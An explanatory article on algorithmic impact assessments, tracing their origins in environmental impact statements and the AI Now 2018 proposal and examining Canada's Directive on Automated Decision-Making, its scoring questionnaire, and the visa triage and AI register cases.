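# Algorithmic impact assessments: how governments and companies try to foresee harm before deployment

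## What an algorithmic impact assessment is and where it came from

Suppose a county's child-welfare office wants to buy software that scores incoming reports of abuse, so staff know which families to visit first. Before signing the contract, officials write down what the software does, which children it could overlook and which families it could wrongly flag, how serious each kind of mistake would be, and what they will do to prevent it. They publish the document. Residents object to parts of it, and the office either changes its plan or explains why it won't.

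An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is a structured examination, carried out before an automated system is used, of the harms it could cause and the measures against them, called mitigations. Either the developer, which builds the system, or the deployer, which uses it on people, may do the assessment. The idea gained ground in the late 2010s, when public agencies already used software to help decide where to send police, how to rate teachers and which children went to which school. Few of these agencies had any duty to tell the public about it.

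Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021) point out in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* that people often confuse AIAs with audits. An audit checks a system's behaviour against a standard, usually once the system is finished or running. In the Gender Shades project, for example, the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini and her collaborators tested facial recognition products from large technology companies and found them least accurate on the faces of darker-skinned women. A follow-up study a year later found these products significantly less biased than others the first study had left out (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*). Public embarrassment seems to have pushed the companies to reduce the bias. But auditors who work outside the company, as these did, rarely see design documents, can't order changes, and start only after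 the product has reached people.

An auditor also has to know beforehand what a bad result looks like. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst cites a satirical paper in which an imaginary algorithm that picks elderly people to turn into food passes standard checks for fairness, accountability and transparency. Selbst wants builders to answer open questions instead, such as which data they used, why they chose it and what they expect to follow from that choice, because the answers may reveal problems that nobody had thought to put on a checklist. He would count an audit as an AIA if it did the same work early enough.

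### From environmental statements to software

Algorithmic impact assessments are modeled on the environmental impact statement, which the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required federal agencies to write when planning major projects. The agency described the likely effects, compared the reasonable alternatives, published a draft for public comment and answered the comments in the final version. The law also covered private projects that needed federal money or a federal permit, so, as Selbst notes, companies have been writing impact assessments for as long as governments have.

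Congress had stated large environmental goals in the Act, but the courts enforced only its procedural requirements. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the law was "essentially procedural", so an agency that had properly considered the environmental damage could still go ahead. Selbst thinks this ruling fixed the American idea of an impact assessment as a duty to examine possible harm that doesn't restrict the final decision.

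Privacy impact assessments came next, when the E-Government Act of 2002 required federal agencies to write them. They largely lacked the public comment that had made environmental impact statements effective. An agency assesses its own effect on privacy and then, according to Metcalf and colleagues, asserts that its assessment is adequate. As a result, quality varied. Selbst cites research on two federal agencies that both planned to use radio-tag chips but produced vastly different assessments under the same law. European data protection law later introduced the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for high-risk processing of personal data.

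In 2016, a group of scholars who worked on fairness in AI made the first public call to do something similar for algorithms. They drafted a "social impact statement", a set of questions for builders to answer at the design stage, before launch and after launch. A year later, Selbst proposed impact statements for predictive policing.

### The 2018 proposal

In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, published *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, the version that most later schemes were written in response to. Dillon Reisman, Jason Schultz, Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker wrote it for public agencies and modeled it on the environmental impact statement. They conceded that such statements had by no means solved environmental degradation, but credited them with making agencies more sensitive to environmental values and informing the public about difficult science. Their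 process has five stages.

The assessment begins with a review before purchase, while the agency can still walk away or negotiate terms. This review is meant to cover every way an agency might acquire a system, because many systems bypass ordinary procurement. The data analysis company Palantir gave its platform to the New Orleans police for free under an agreement dated February 2012, which made it less visible to the city council. Seattle's police got a surveillance drone through a federal grant, and police departments in New York and Los Angeles bought surveillance equipment with money from private foundations.

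As part of that review the agency makes four disclosures, in a fixed order:

1. It publishes its own definition of an "automated decision system".
2. It describes each system it has or wants, including the purpose, the reach, the rules for internal use and the timetable.
3. It assesses each system for inaccuracy, bias and harm to communities, and sets out what it will do about them.
4. It proposes a way for outside researchers to examine the system once it is running.

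The definition comes first because it determines which systems an agency has to assess. A definition that is too broad would cover the spell-checker in a word processor, while one that is too narrow would leave out the software that assigns children to schools. European law's definition of profiling, for example, concerns predictions about a person, so it would miss a policing tool that forecasts crime by street. Reisman and colleagues also wanted the "system" to include the people around the software, since a judge or police officer who misreads a risk score can do as much damage as a bad score.

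The public then has a comment period to question the disclosures and submit evidence. After that, anyone who thinks the agency hid a system, assessed it poorly or let the vendor withhold too much as trade secrets can go to an oversight body or, if the agency won't fix the problem, to court. This challenge is meant to be able to prevent a system's use. Finally, the agency renews the assessment regularly, perhaps every two years, with a new round of comment and challenge. If little has changed, a light update is enough.

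The proposal rightly discusses trade secrecy at length, because a vendor that refuses to reveal test results can make the whole assessment useless. It recommends that agencies negotiate before purchase, when they have the most leverage, and write into the contract that the vendor waives secrecy over information about testing, validation and unequal effects on different groups. An agency with several bidders can do this, but it will be harder for one that has a single supplier or is being offered the system for free.

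New Orleans was the main cautionary example for Reisman and colleagues. After a journalist revealed the Palantir arrangement in early 2018, the mayor's office let the contract expire. Reisman and colleagues argue that an assessment would have led to a stricter review and possibly rejection. A council that had read the assessment might well have accepted the free software anyway. But the proposal would at least have required someone outside the police to look at the arrangement, which had lasted about six years without such a requirement.

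### Impacts and harms

Assessors cannot record suffering directly, so they record something they can name and rate, which the field calls an impact. Harm is the damage that a person or group actually suffers, whether or not an assessment recorded it. In a simple example from *Assembling Accountability* (2021), published by the New York research institute Data & Society, a hiring algorithm makes more errors about women than about men. The difference in error rates is the impact, and the harm is that a woman unfairly misses out on the job.

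Metcalf and colleagues, most of them from the same institute, based their argument on that gap. They argue that impacts are constructs, meaning that several parties with different stakes agree on what to measure and use the result as a proxy for harm. People choose these measures and can choose badly, though this doesn't make impacts unreal. In an environmental assessment, the expert estimates how much of a pollutant a river will carry with and without the project. That estimate doesn't include the illness of a child downstream. Connecting the two requires a chemist who knows how the toxin moves through groundwater, a clinician who knows what it does to the body and a psychologist who knows how exposed children learn. Assessments can fail to make this connection for decades. Limits on lead exposure based on official risk assessments allowed levels that later research linked to cognitive and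 behavioural damage in children.

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is a real software example similar to the imaginary county above. In 2015 its child-welfare office asked for bids to build a tool that would help call screeners choose which reports to investigate. The resulting system predicted how likely another report about the same child was if screeners set a report aside, and how likely the child was to end up in foster care if they investigated. The writer Virginia Eubanks, whose criticism Metcalf and colleagues discuss, observed that both predictions concern what callers and officials do, not whether a child is abused. If officials have been quicker to remove children from poor families, a model that fits their past decisions will predict more such removals and will score well when tested against those records. An assessment that took "accuracy" as its impact could therefore have missed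 this problem. No AIA law applied to the county, but experts of several kinds examined the tool anyway, making it one of the most closely studied systems in American government.

The other case in the paper is starker. In 2018 Facebook hired the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar, where critics accused the platform of a key role in a conflict that drove some 650,000 Rohingya refugees into Bangladesh. The consultants worked through the standard list of rights and recorded, under the right to security, that accounts spreading hate speech or inciting violence might not be removed. By Metcalf and colleagues' count, the report mentions genocide twice, once about Facebook's removal of military officials and once about help that Facebook might offer to victims, and never mentions the refugee crisis. An assessment can evidently follow its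 method faithfully and still leave out what prompted it. This one also came after the refugees had fled, though it had some effect, as it was part of the reason Facebook removed accounts linked to the military, including the commander-in-chief's.

Some harms escape measurement for a different reason, which Data & Society calls the specification dilemma. A system can cause damage by failing or by working exactly as its makers intended. Facial recognition can put an innocent person in jail by misidentifying them, but even a system that is always accurate can frighten people away from a demonstration, and error rates don't measure that effect.

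Metcalf and colleagues argue that impacts drift away from harms because assessors rely on the measures available to them. Computer scientists have built good measures of unequal error rates, largely for the groups that American employment law protects, because companies want to limit their liability and agencies want to show compliance. Assessors then find what those measures can detect. They also cannot prove that they caught all the harms, because their only evidence is the assessment whose completeness is in question. Metcalf and colleagues call this circular problem the "assessor's regress".

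Its solution is a forum, meaning a body to which the assessor must answer and which can question, judge or sanction. The forum may be a regulator, a court or, in some cases, the public. Engineers, social scientists and people affected by the system contribute their knowledge, and the forum decides whether the list of harms is good enough. This is sensible, but a forum can settle the dispute without making the measure reflect the harm any better, and even a committee that includes everyone can agree on a poor proxy. Only later observation can show whether it chose well.

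### Five questions for any assessment

When the organisation that runs a system is also its own forum, it gets to decide what compliance means. Metcalf and colleagues call this "legal endogeneity", a term from the legal sociologists Lauren Edelman and Shauhin Talesh. Companies respond to a vague law with their own procedures, and those procedures become the accepted meaning of the law. How the parts of an assessment fit together therefore matters a great deal. Data & Society compared existing kinds of impact assessment, from environmental to human rights reviews, and found ten components common to all of them. Watkins and colleagues define each one. The ten components can be condensed into five questions, which are answered below for the 2018 proposal.

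| Question | Components it gathers | Answer in the 2018 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses? | Assessors | The agency that wants the system; outside researchers study it once it runs |
| When? | Catalysing event, time frame | Before the agency acquires the system, then on a schedule such as every two years |
| What counts as an impact? | Method, impacts, harms | Effects on fairness, justice, bias and due process, which the agency identifies and discusses with communities |
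| Who sees the result? | Public access, public consultation | Everyone, with a period for comment |
| Who can stop the system? | Sources of legitimacy, actors and forum, redress | The agency itself, or an oversight body or court after a challenge |

Watkins and colleagues warn that public participation is not the same as accountability to the public. Residents may read and comment on an entire assessment while nobody has a duty to act on what they say. The power to stop a system usually comes from a statute. Santa Clara County in California created this power in 2016, when it required its elected board to approve new surveillance technology before use. An agency could adopt most of what Reisman and colleagues proposed on its own, but a binding challenge requires a body with authority over the agency.

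### What firms do with the requirement

The 2018 proposal concerned public agencies. Selbst asked what would happen if a law made private companies assess their own systems, and he began with two aims of such a law. The first is to make the people who build a system think about its effects early, while it is still easy to change. The second is to record their decisions and reasons, so that regulators and the public can learn enough to write better rules later. Impact assessments suit situations where effects are hard to measure, only the builders know enough to estimate them, and they have little reason to do so unprompted. Selbst thinks algorithms fit that description closely.

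But if only the firm knows enough to assess its system, the firm decides in practice how hard to look. Selbst bases this concern not on an assumption of bad faith but on research into how organisations respond to legal duties, above all Edelman's work on employment law. She found that firms would rather talk about diversity than discrimination because they can give business reasons for diversity. They appoint officers and hold trainings, which judges come to accept as evidence of compliance even where the workplace hasn't changed. The legal scholar Ari Waldman similarly found that companies took data security more seriously than consumer privacy, since a breach has a clearer effect on profits. Selbst expects that staff carrying out AIAs will likewise turn the question of whom a system could hurt into one of what it could cost the company, and that they will usually put the company first when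 the two conflict.

That weakens the first aim most. It also weakens the second, because a company that fears competitors and critics will write vague documents, but Selbst thinks the second aim can survive. Regulators can learn how hiring algorithms go wrong without an honest account from every firm that makes one, because beyond a certain number of accounts, similar companies will mostly report similar problems. He adds tentatively that firms don't all behave alike. A study of American trucking found that companies with large fleets and well-known names were more likely to go further than environmental law required. Once leaders set a standard, others may copy it.

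This reasoning has a gap, because the firms that document candidly are unlikely to be representative, and the systems most in need of study may well belong to firms that don't. Selbst's own remedy, which helps a little, is to write concrete minimum standards into the law, so that no firm can weaken them through interpretation, and to use open-ended questions for the rest. He admits that firms facing hard rules tend to treat the regulator as an opponent and do only what the rules require.

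Governments have these problems too. *Impact assessment in governments*, a Scottish Government literature review covering five countries, describes almost 10,000 regulatory assessments that Swedish bodies produced over five years in the 2000s. The overwhelming majority were only a few sentences long. In another study, only half of 54 health assessments of policies reached the decision-makers. A third study examined 31 regulatory assessments from the EU and the UK and found that 16 were used perfunctorily and 13 were really used to understand the problem, with some counted in more than one category. The review cautions that academics find it easier to criticise than to praise, and it also cites 47 health assessments in Australia and New Zealand, many of which led to real changes.

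### How accurate the forecasts have been

An AIA is still a forecast, even when an organisation does it early and in good faith and publishes the result. AIAs are too new to have much of a record, and in 2021 Watkins and colleagues saw little evidence on whether they work at all. Environmental assessment has existed for half a century, but only a handful of studies have tried to verify its predictions, according to *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment* from EIANZ, the professional institute for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand.

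One of the best-known audits is Ralf Buckley's study of Australian forecasts, *Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia* (Buckley 1991). He reviewed 181 environmental impact statements and found the predictions less than 50 per cent accurate, according to *Who's assessing the assessments*, an article in the trade magazine Canadian Consulting Engineer that took the figure from a book by Joanne Treweek. The figure is rough because the article doesn't specify how close a prediction had to be to count as accurate.

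In a British study, Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) used site visits, interviews and documents to trace 865 predictions from the environmental statements of 28 projects that had received planning permission. They could check only 488 of the predictions (56 per cent). Of those, 383 (79 per cent) were accurate or nearly so.

The 79 per cent figure seems far better than Buckley's result, but it leaves out 377 predictions that the researchers could not check. Only 44 per cent of all 865 predictions were confirmed. The true share could be anywhere from 44 per cent, if none of the unchecked predictions came true, to about 88 per cent, if all of them did. The range is still that wide after half a century of practice, and Treweek blamed a lack of monitoring for holding back ecological prediction as a whole. *Environmental auditing*, an audit of artificial waterways in Western Australia, reported encouraging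 results. It checked separately whether the forecasts were accurate and whether the conditions meant to limit the damage had taken effect. This distinction is useful because a prediction of minor harm often assumes that somebody will carry out the mitigation.

The percentages themselves should not be applied to software. Software is easier to forecast in one respect, because a developer can test a program on thousands of past cases before anyone depends on it, which is impossible with a harbour. In most other respects it looks harder. A vendor can change a program overnight, whereas a harbour stays roughly as built. The effect of a risk score also depends on how officials use it, which is harder to predict than how pollution spreads through water. Watkins and colleagues add that algorithmic harms often fall on scattered people far from the system, grow with its scale, or arise only when several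 systems interact. Many agencies have also never recorded how well their staff made decisions before the software was introduced, so assessors lack the kind of baseline that water quality provides in an environmental assessment.

The problem of the 377 does carry over. Nobody can learn from a forecast that can't be checked, and assessors have a strong incentive to write that kind. "The tool may affect low-income families" can never turn out false. The county at the start could instead write that families on public benefits now receive, say, 38 per cent of visits and will receive no more than 40 per cent in the first year. It could then check the forecast against its own records, although a count of visits doesn't measure what a wrongly accused family goes through.

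## Canada's scored questionnaire

In March 2019, less than a year after AI Now published its proposal, Canada's Treasury Board launched the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which made impact assessments compulsory for many of the federal government's own systems. The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that oversees how departments manage money, staff and technology. Officials had begun drafting the directive in October 2017, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, so the two schemes took shape at about the same time. The directive took effect on 1 April 2019, and new systems had to comply from 1 April 2020.

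A department that wants to automate a decision fills in an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Many answers carry points. The total puts the system at one of four impact levels, and the level determines which safeguards the department must adopt. AI Now had pictured a written account that residents could read and dispute. A score is quicker to produce and harder to ignore, since duties follow from it automatically, but the safeguards also depend heavily on how officials chose the points.

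### Which systems need an assessment

Reisman and colleagues wanted every agency to publish its own definition of an automated decision system. Canadian departments share one. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the term means any technology that assists or replaces the judgement of a human decision-maker, so a plain set of rules can count as well as machine learning. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists five conditions, and a system needs an assessment only if it meets all of them:

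1. A federal department uses it. About 97 institutions count as departments.
2. The department developed or bought it after 1 April 2020, or has significantly changed it since.
3. It plays some part in an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests.
4. It replaces or assists human judgement.
5. It is in production, so that its outputs affect real people.

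The third and fourth conditions settle most of the difficult cases. A program needs an assessment if it sorts applications by complexity using machine-derived criteria, but not if it sorts them by age and province because the law lists those criteria, since that sorting involves no judgement. The directive covers a chatbot that recommends a course of action to an officer, but not one that sends members of the public to government websites. It also excludes spam filters and tools that check whether an applicant has filled in every field.

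The directive's assessment requirement is fairly broad. It applies even when an officer makes the final decision and the system only produces a summary that the officer reads while deciding. It also applies to pilots that contribute to decisions about real people. Work on sample data in a test environment is exempt because the government didn't want to burden researchers.

Most of the gaps in the directive are institutions it does not cover. It excludes the Canada Revenue Agency, which makes decisions about nearly every adult in the country, because of the statute that governs the agency. It also excludes watchdogs such as the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner, and the Canadian Armed Forces, though not the Department of National Defence. National security systems are exempt, although the government urges departments to follow as much of the directive as secrecy allows. Because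 the directive concerns decisions and assessments "about a client", it probably would not cover software that forecasts crime by street, which also falls outside the European definition of profiling.

### Assessing twice, publishing once

The department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, when the result can still shape the project. It does so again before the system goes into production, to check that the answers describe the system it built. An assistant deputy minister, a senior civil servant in the department that will use the system, is normally responsible. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the official page on the questionnaire, a team with several kinds of expertise should fill it in. Departmental lawyers must join at the concept stage, before anyone builds or buys the system, and privacy officials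 review the answers before publication.

The department has to publish only the second version, which it posts on the Open Government Portal, in English and French, before launch. By then it has usually spent its money, and the directive doesn't provide a comment period. The directive provides for challenges to individual decisions but not to the assessment itself. Under the 2018 proposal, residents would have seen the disclosures before the purchase and could have gone to court over a poor disclosure. Treasury Board staff's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, written for a consultation, lists the timing of release among the directive's challenges and risks.

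The department must also update the assessment on a schedule, and whenever the system's functions or scope change. A reassessment trigger is a change, specified in advance, that obliges a deployer to assess again. The scope guide gives examples of changes that would bring a system older than the directive under its rules, such as new analytical capabilities, a different group of clients or a new service. Security patches and routine retraining would not. Canadian departments choose the interval between scheduled updates themselves, whereas AI Now suggested renewal every two years. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat advises that departments may want to review more often if a system handles many cases or has one of the two highest impact levels.

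### What each level requires

The levels range from Level I, little or no impact with brief and reversible effects, to Level IV, very high impact with irreversible and perpetual effects. The table gives the main duties in the April 2023 text of the directive. The Treasury Board amended the text again in June 2025 and kept the four levels.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
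| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Final decision | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A human decides | A human decides |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Notice and a published description of the system |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and a completed course | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
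| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

Some duties apply at every level. Departments must test the data and the model for unintended bias before launch, monitor the outcomes afterwards and tell people how they can challenge a decision. If a department licenses proprietary software, the vendor must deliver every released version, and the government keeps the right to test it or have outsiders test it for an audit, an investigation or a court case. Reisman and colleagues had hoped agencies would negotiate such terms contract by contract. A rule for all departments is stronger because a vendor that refuses the terms can't sell this kind of system to any federal department.

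A department is most likely to care about the step from Level II to Level III. Up to Level II, the system may decide cases with no person involved, but from Level III a human has to make every final decision, which can cancel much of the saving that led the department to automate. The department also has to publish a description of the system, put staff through a training course and get the signature of its deputy head, the top civil servant.

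A peer reviewer examines the questionnaire and its supporting documents for technical soundness, ethical considerations and the integrity of the content, according to the Government of Canada's peer review guide (2025). The department chooses the reviewer, who may be an academic, a researcher at a non-governmental organisation, an official from another public body or a paid contractor. The department must publish the review or a plain summary of it before the system launches. Instead of choosing a reviewer, it may publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

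A system needs approval from outside the department before launch only if it reaches Level IV. At Level III the deputy head approves it, and this official presumably wants the department's projects to succeed. The Treasury Board's staff oversee compliance at all levels, and the Board can impose any penalty that the Financial Administration Act allows. The Board can therefore hold departments to account, though for most systems it could act only after something had gone wrong.

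### How the points add up

The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Risk answers add to the raw impact score, and mitigation answers add to a separate mitigation score.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
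| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, which means at least 62 of 77 points, the department takes 15% off the raw impact score to get the current score. Otherwise, the current score equals the raw impact score. The current score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level: up to 25% is Level I, 26% to 50% is Level II, 51% to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

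A system with 90 raw points has 53% of 169, which puts it at Level III. If the department has 62 mitigation points, the score falls by 13.5 to 76.5, or 45%, and the system drops to Level II. With 61 mitigation points, the score stays at 90. Level III requires a human to make the final decision, so one more mitigation point removes that requirement. Raising the mitigation score from 20 to 61, or from 62 to 77, does not change the system's score.

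The deduction changes the level only for systems a little above a boundary. Raw scores from 85 to 99 can fall from Level III to Level II, those from 127 to 149 from Level IV to Level III, and those from 43 to 49 from Level II to Level I. Above 149, no amount of mitigation moves the system out of Level IV. (The published bands are in whole percentages and don't assign a score such as 25.4%. These ranges put it in the higher level, as did a user who complained on GitHub, where the tool's developers keep its code, that people found the percentages confusing.)

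Because the deduction is a percentage, the riskiest systems get the largest reductions. A system with 50 raw points can lose 7.5 of them, while one with 140 can lose 21 and avoid needing the Treasury Board's approval. The mitigation questions mostly concern whether a department has measures such as an audit trail, a recourse process or a privacy assessment. A department can have all of these and still run a system that makes bad decisions. Departments that reduce risk may well deserve lighter duties, but the credit would be easier to defend if it depended on test results.

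The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat says that adopting the safeguards a level requires doesn't lower the level. Only a new assessment can change it. But every project has to complete a new assessment before production, and some of the required safeguards resemble the measures that earn mitigation points. A project could therefore start at Level III, adopt the required safeguards and finish at Level II.

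Consultation is worth at most 10 of the 77 mitigation points. A department that consulted nobody, and so earned none of those 10, could still qualify for the deduction. The other measures are worth up to 67 points, five more than it needs.

The risk side is odd in a similar way, because questions about data are worth 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for impact, which covers rights, equality, dignity, privacy, health, economic interests and the environment. A system with the worst possible answer to every impact question, and no points elsewhere, would reach 31%, or Level II. A real system with such severe effects would surely also score points for its data and its decision. Still, adding all the points together can hide a grave effect on one right among mild answers about other matters, which is why some assessment methods rate each right separately.

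One low-scoring example is a system in Canada's employment insurance programme that picks out cases where recalculating a claim won't change the result, so that officers can set them aside. If a client asks about a file, officers recalculate it. *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* lists a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The system got no deduction, so its current score is also 30, which places it at Level I. A deduction would not have changed the level, because Level I is the lowest. At that level the department needs no peer review, public notice or outside approval.

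Respondents can watch the score change as they answer. The classroom study *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) identifies this real-time scoring as the main difference between the Canadian form and the others it examined, including a US federal template and Microsoft's. According to the front page of an older version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, the answers stay in the user's browser, and users may repeat the questionnaire as often as they like. This helps an honest team see which features of a design create risk. It would equally help a team looking for the most favourable answers it could defend, and a team with 86 raw points would need to find only two. There's no direct evidence that departments do this. The final answers are public and a senior official is responsible for them, which must discourage cruder attempts.

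### When nobody knows the answer

Under the questionnaire's instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score.

Entering the lowest option when the answer is unknown is cautious on the mitigation questions, because a department that can't say whether it has a safeguard gets no credit for one. On the risk questions it has the opposite effect, because an unknown danger is scored as if it were absent. Suppose the vendor of the system with 90 raw points won't explain how its algorithm reaches its outputs or where some of its data came from, and accurate answers to those questions are worth six points. The department enters the lowest options, so the raw score drops to 84 and the system lands just under 50%, at Level II, without any mitigation measures.

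Such a rule makes sense at the start of a project, when the team has barely begun the design and much of the first assessment is guesswork. If every unknown counted as the worst case, many harmless projects would start at Level III or IV, and departments might put off the first assessment until they had answers, which would defeat its purpose. The team should replace its guesses in the second assessment.

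By the second assessment, though, departments have little excuse for not knowing an answer. A department that is about to use a system on the public ought to know how it works, and a vendor's refusal to explain it is itself a risk. The obvious fix is to keep scoring unknown answers at the lowest option during the design stage, but require the highest option before production. Departments would then have a reason to use their right of access to proprietary software. At the least, a published assessment could show how many answers were unknown, so that readers could judge how much to trust the impact level.

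### The visa triage system

A triage system at Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada shows what a completed assessment looks like and what it can leave out. The department receives large numbers of applications from abroad for temporary resident visas, which many visitors need. The system sorts these applications by complexity and approves the eligibility of some straightforward applicants without an officer. Only officers can refuse an application. Every application still goes to an officer, who checks whether the person is admissible to Canada and may reconsider their eligibility.

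Without the directive, the public would know little of this. A 2015 change to immigration law authorised officers to use any automated system that the minister made available to them. According to Bélanger and Bergevin-Estable's *Revisiting 'who gets in'* (2025), this left transparency optional until 2021, so they had to rely on access-to-information requests for their research. They consider the directive the only other significant obligation on the department since then.

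The assessment put the triage system at Level II, moderate impact. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared the assessment and the published peer review with what applicants write online. They found that the department had rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", on the grounds that the system only triages, automates only favourable decisions, and follows immigration law.

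The National Research Council, a federal research body, did the peer review. The model is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no splits that a person can follow from top to bottom. The reviewers praised its transparency, called the overall approach "excellent, simple and clear", and endorsed retraining the model every three months. They also recommended trying more complex models, such as neural networks, but the department declined because those are harder to explain. This is a good result for an impact assessment, since the department gave up some possible accuracy for a system that people can inspect.

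The "little to no impact" rating is harder to accept because it reflects only the effect on applicants whom the system approves. The system can't wrongly refuse a visa, since it can only approve, but it sends everyone else to an officer. Whether those applicants are worse off than before depends on how the department uses the time it saves. Everyone may get an answer sooner if it moves officers to the harder files; otherwise, only the easy cases speed up. Das and colleagues found little in the assessment about how the system sets its tiers or how routing affects what happens to an application.

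The department also withheld the system's rules and its results for each applicant from officers. This should keep officers from deferring to the system. But an officer who receives a file for a full eligibility review can presumably work out that the system did not approve it, and may read it with more suspicion.

Past decisions may also affect which applicants the model counts as straightforward. The peer reviewers discussed how the department handled the small share of refusals in its data, so the model evidently learned from past outcomes. If officers used to be stricter with some nationalities, the model may send more of those applicants to the slower queue, much as Allegheny County's tool could repeat old habits in the treatment of poor families. The assessment covers bias testing and mentions gender in particular, but according to Das and colleagues, it doesn't substantially address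 nationality or applicants' finances.

The form makes such questions hard for outsiders to pursue. Only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a long written answer, and most of the rest are yes-or-no questions. A reader can learn that the department has a bias-testing process, audit trails and a log of when officers overrode the system, but the underlying documents are not public, according to repeated notes in the assessment. Das and colleagues conclude that outsiders can't verify many of the department's claims about fairness.

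To find out how applicants experience the process, the researchers collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration. Software sorted the posts into 42 topics, and the researchers closely read the three about temporary visas, which covered refusals, delays, and when and how to apply. In the posts about refusals, people tried to work out why an officer had turned an application down. One wrote that a friend with a layover of about four hours in Canada had been refused a visa, partly for lack of money, despite reporting 1,500 Canadian dollars for the stay. Others asked whether a US visa would speed up the process, or how much money to show in a bank account.

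The posts about delays are the most relevant to the rating. People planning around weddings, job offers and courses compared waits of many months and tried to predict their own from the official average. One woman had applied for visas for her parents so they could be with her when her baby was born, and feared that a second refusal would hurt their chances later. The impact section of the Treasury Board's list of risk areas covers how long a decision lasts and whether it can be reversed. A visa refusal looks fairly mild by both measures, because the applicant can apply again. But the list doesn't include the wait for the decision, which could bring the parents' visas too late for the birth.

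This evidence has weaknesses. The three clusters made up about 5% of the posts, or some 160, and people who had trouble with immigration are more likely to post about it than those whose visas came through quickly. Deleted posts are missing, and Das and colleagues say the discussions don't represent public opinion. More important, applicants can't see how the system sorted them, and officers made the refusals that applicants describe, so the posts can't show that triage caused any particular delay or refusal. Long waits may come from staff shortages or security checks. The study does establish that waiting matters a great deal to some applicants and that the assessment has no proper place for it. Finding out whether triage makes the wait longer or shorter would require the department to publish processing times for each tier and country, from before and after it introduced the system.

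### How many assessments there should be

Early on, the portal held only one assessment, which the Treasury Board had submitted itself, according to a Globe and Mail report cited in Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*. The Treasury Board replied that more would follow. Others have since appeared, including one by the veterans' department on a system that supports decisions about disability benefits, according to World Privacy Forum (2024), a privacy research group.

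The number of assessments that should exist depends on how many systems meet the five conditions, and nobody outside the government can count them. The nearest thing to a list is the federal AI register, which appeared in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in it, from 42 institutions. Many of these systems don't need an assessment, so the difference between 409 and the number of published assessments doesn't measure non-compliance. About 44% were still in development. Large numbers are chatbots, translation tools and document search programs, which take no part in decisions about individuals. The register also includes systems from the Canada Revenue Agency, to which the directive doesn't apply.

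Das and colleagues report that 86% of the systems in the register serve internal purposes. That doesn't put them all outside the directive, because a tool that only civil servants use can still shape a decision about a member of the public, as the visa triage system does. One entry is a model that scores the risk of packages at the border, and another is a tool that highlights "essential details" for officers who review applications to hire temporary foreign workers. The directive seems to cover both. A third system, which the border agency uses to flag high-risk travellers and goods, draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other in the register. Whether the agency had to assess it could depend on when it acquired the software and whether the tool counts as a national security system.

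None of the fields that Das and colleagues describe would settle such cases. An entry gives the system's purpose, users, status, developer and data sources. Almost a quarter of the entries don't specify the system's data practices. Few explain how staff learn to interpret the outputs, and many describe sorting or summarising tasks without mentioning that the system could get them wrong. The researchers studied the register, not the systems, so training or safeguards may exist that the entries don't mention.

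The government calls this list a first version and has asked for comments. Officials assembled it from existing material, including published assessments and answers to parliamentary questions. The most useful addition would be a column linking to each system's impact assessment or, where there is none, stating which condition for requiring one the system does not meet. Anyone could then calculate a compliance rate, and a department that had forgotten a required assessment could not hide the omission without publishing a false reason.

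### The case for the questionnaire

The government's main argument for scoring is that it matches the strictness of a system's safeguards to its risk, as a Treasury Board official explained to the World Privacy Forum. A tool that reorders paperwork therefore doesn't go through the same process as one that could take away somebody's pension. The World Privacy Forum warns that scores can create risks of their own if people misread them or the scoring contains errors. The warning is fair, but without scoring each department would decide case by case how careful to be, and those in a hurry would usually decide that their systems were harmless.

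Canada's fixed form has 106 questions, so officials can't submit just a few sentences, as many Swedish officials did. Every department answers the same list, so none can quietly leave out a topic it would prefer to avoid. The form thus supplies the concrete minimum that Selbst asked for, but it includes few of his open-ended questions. The older version took as little as 35 minutes to complete, not counting the time needed to gather the answers, and anyone can reuse the code for free.

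The government has also revised the tool. The directive calls for a review every two years, and the Treasury Board amended it in 2021, 2023 and 2025. Before the 2023 amendments, officials consulted more than 30 groups, including universities, unions, human rights bodies and other governments. Those amendments widened the directive's scope and added measures on bias testing, explanations, data governance and peer review, along with questions about why the department wanted to automate and how the system would affect people with disabilities. The June 2025 amendments strengthened the accountability of senior officials and the rules on testing and monitoring. The questionnaire also gained more detailed questions about systems and their impacts, and more room for written explanations, which partly addresses the complaint about yes-or-no answers.

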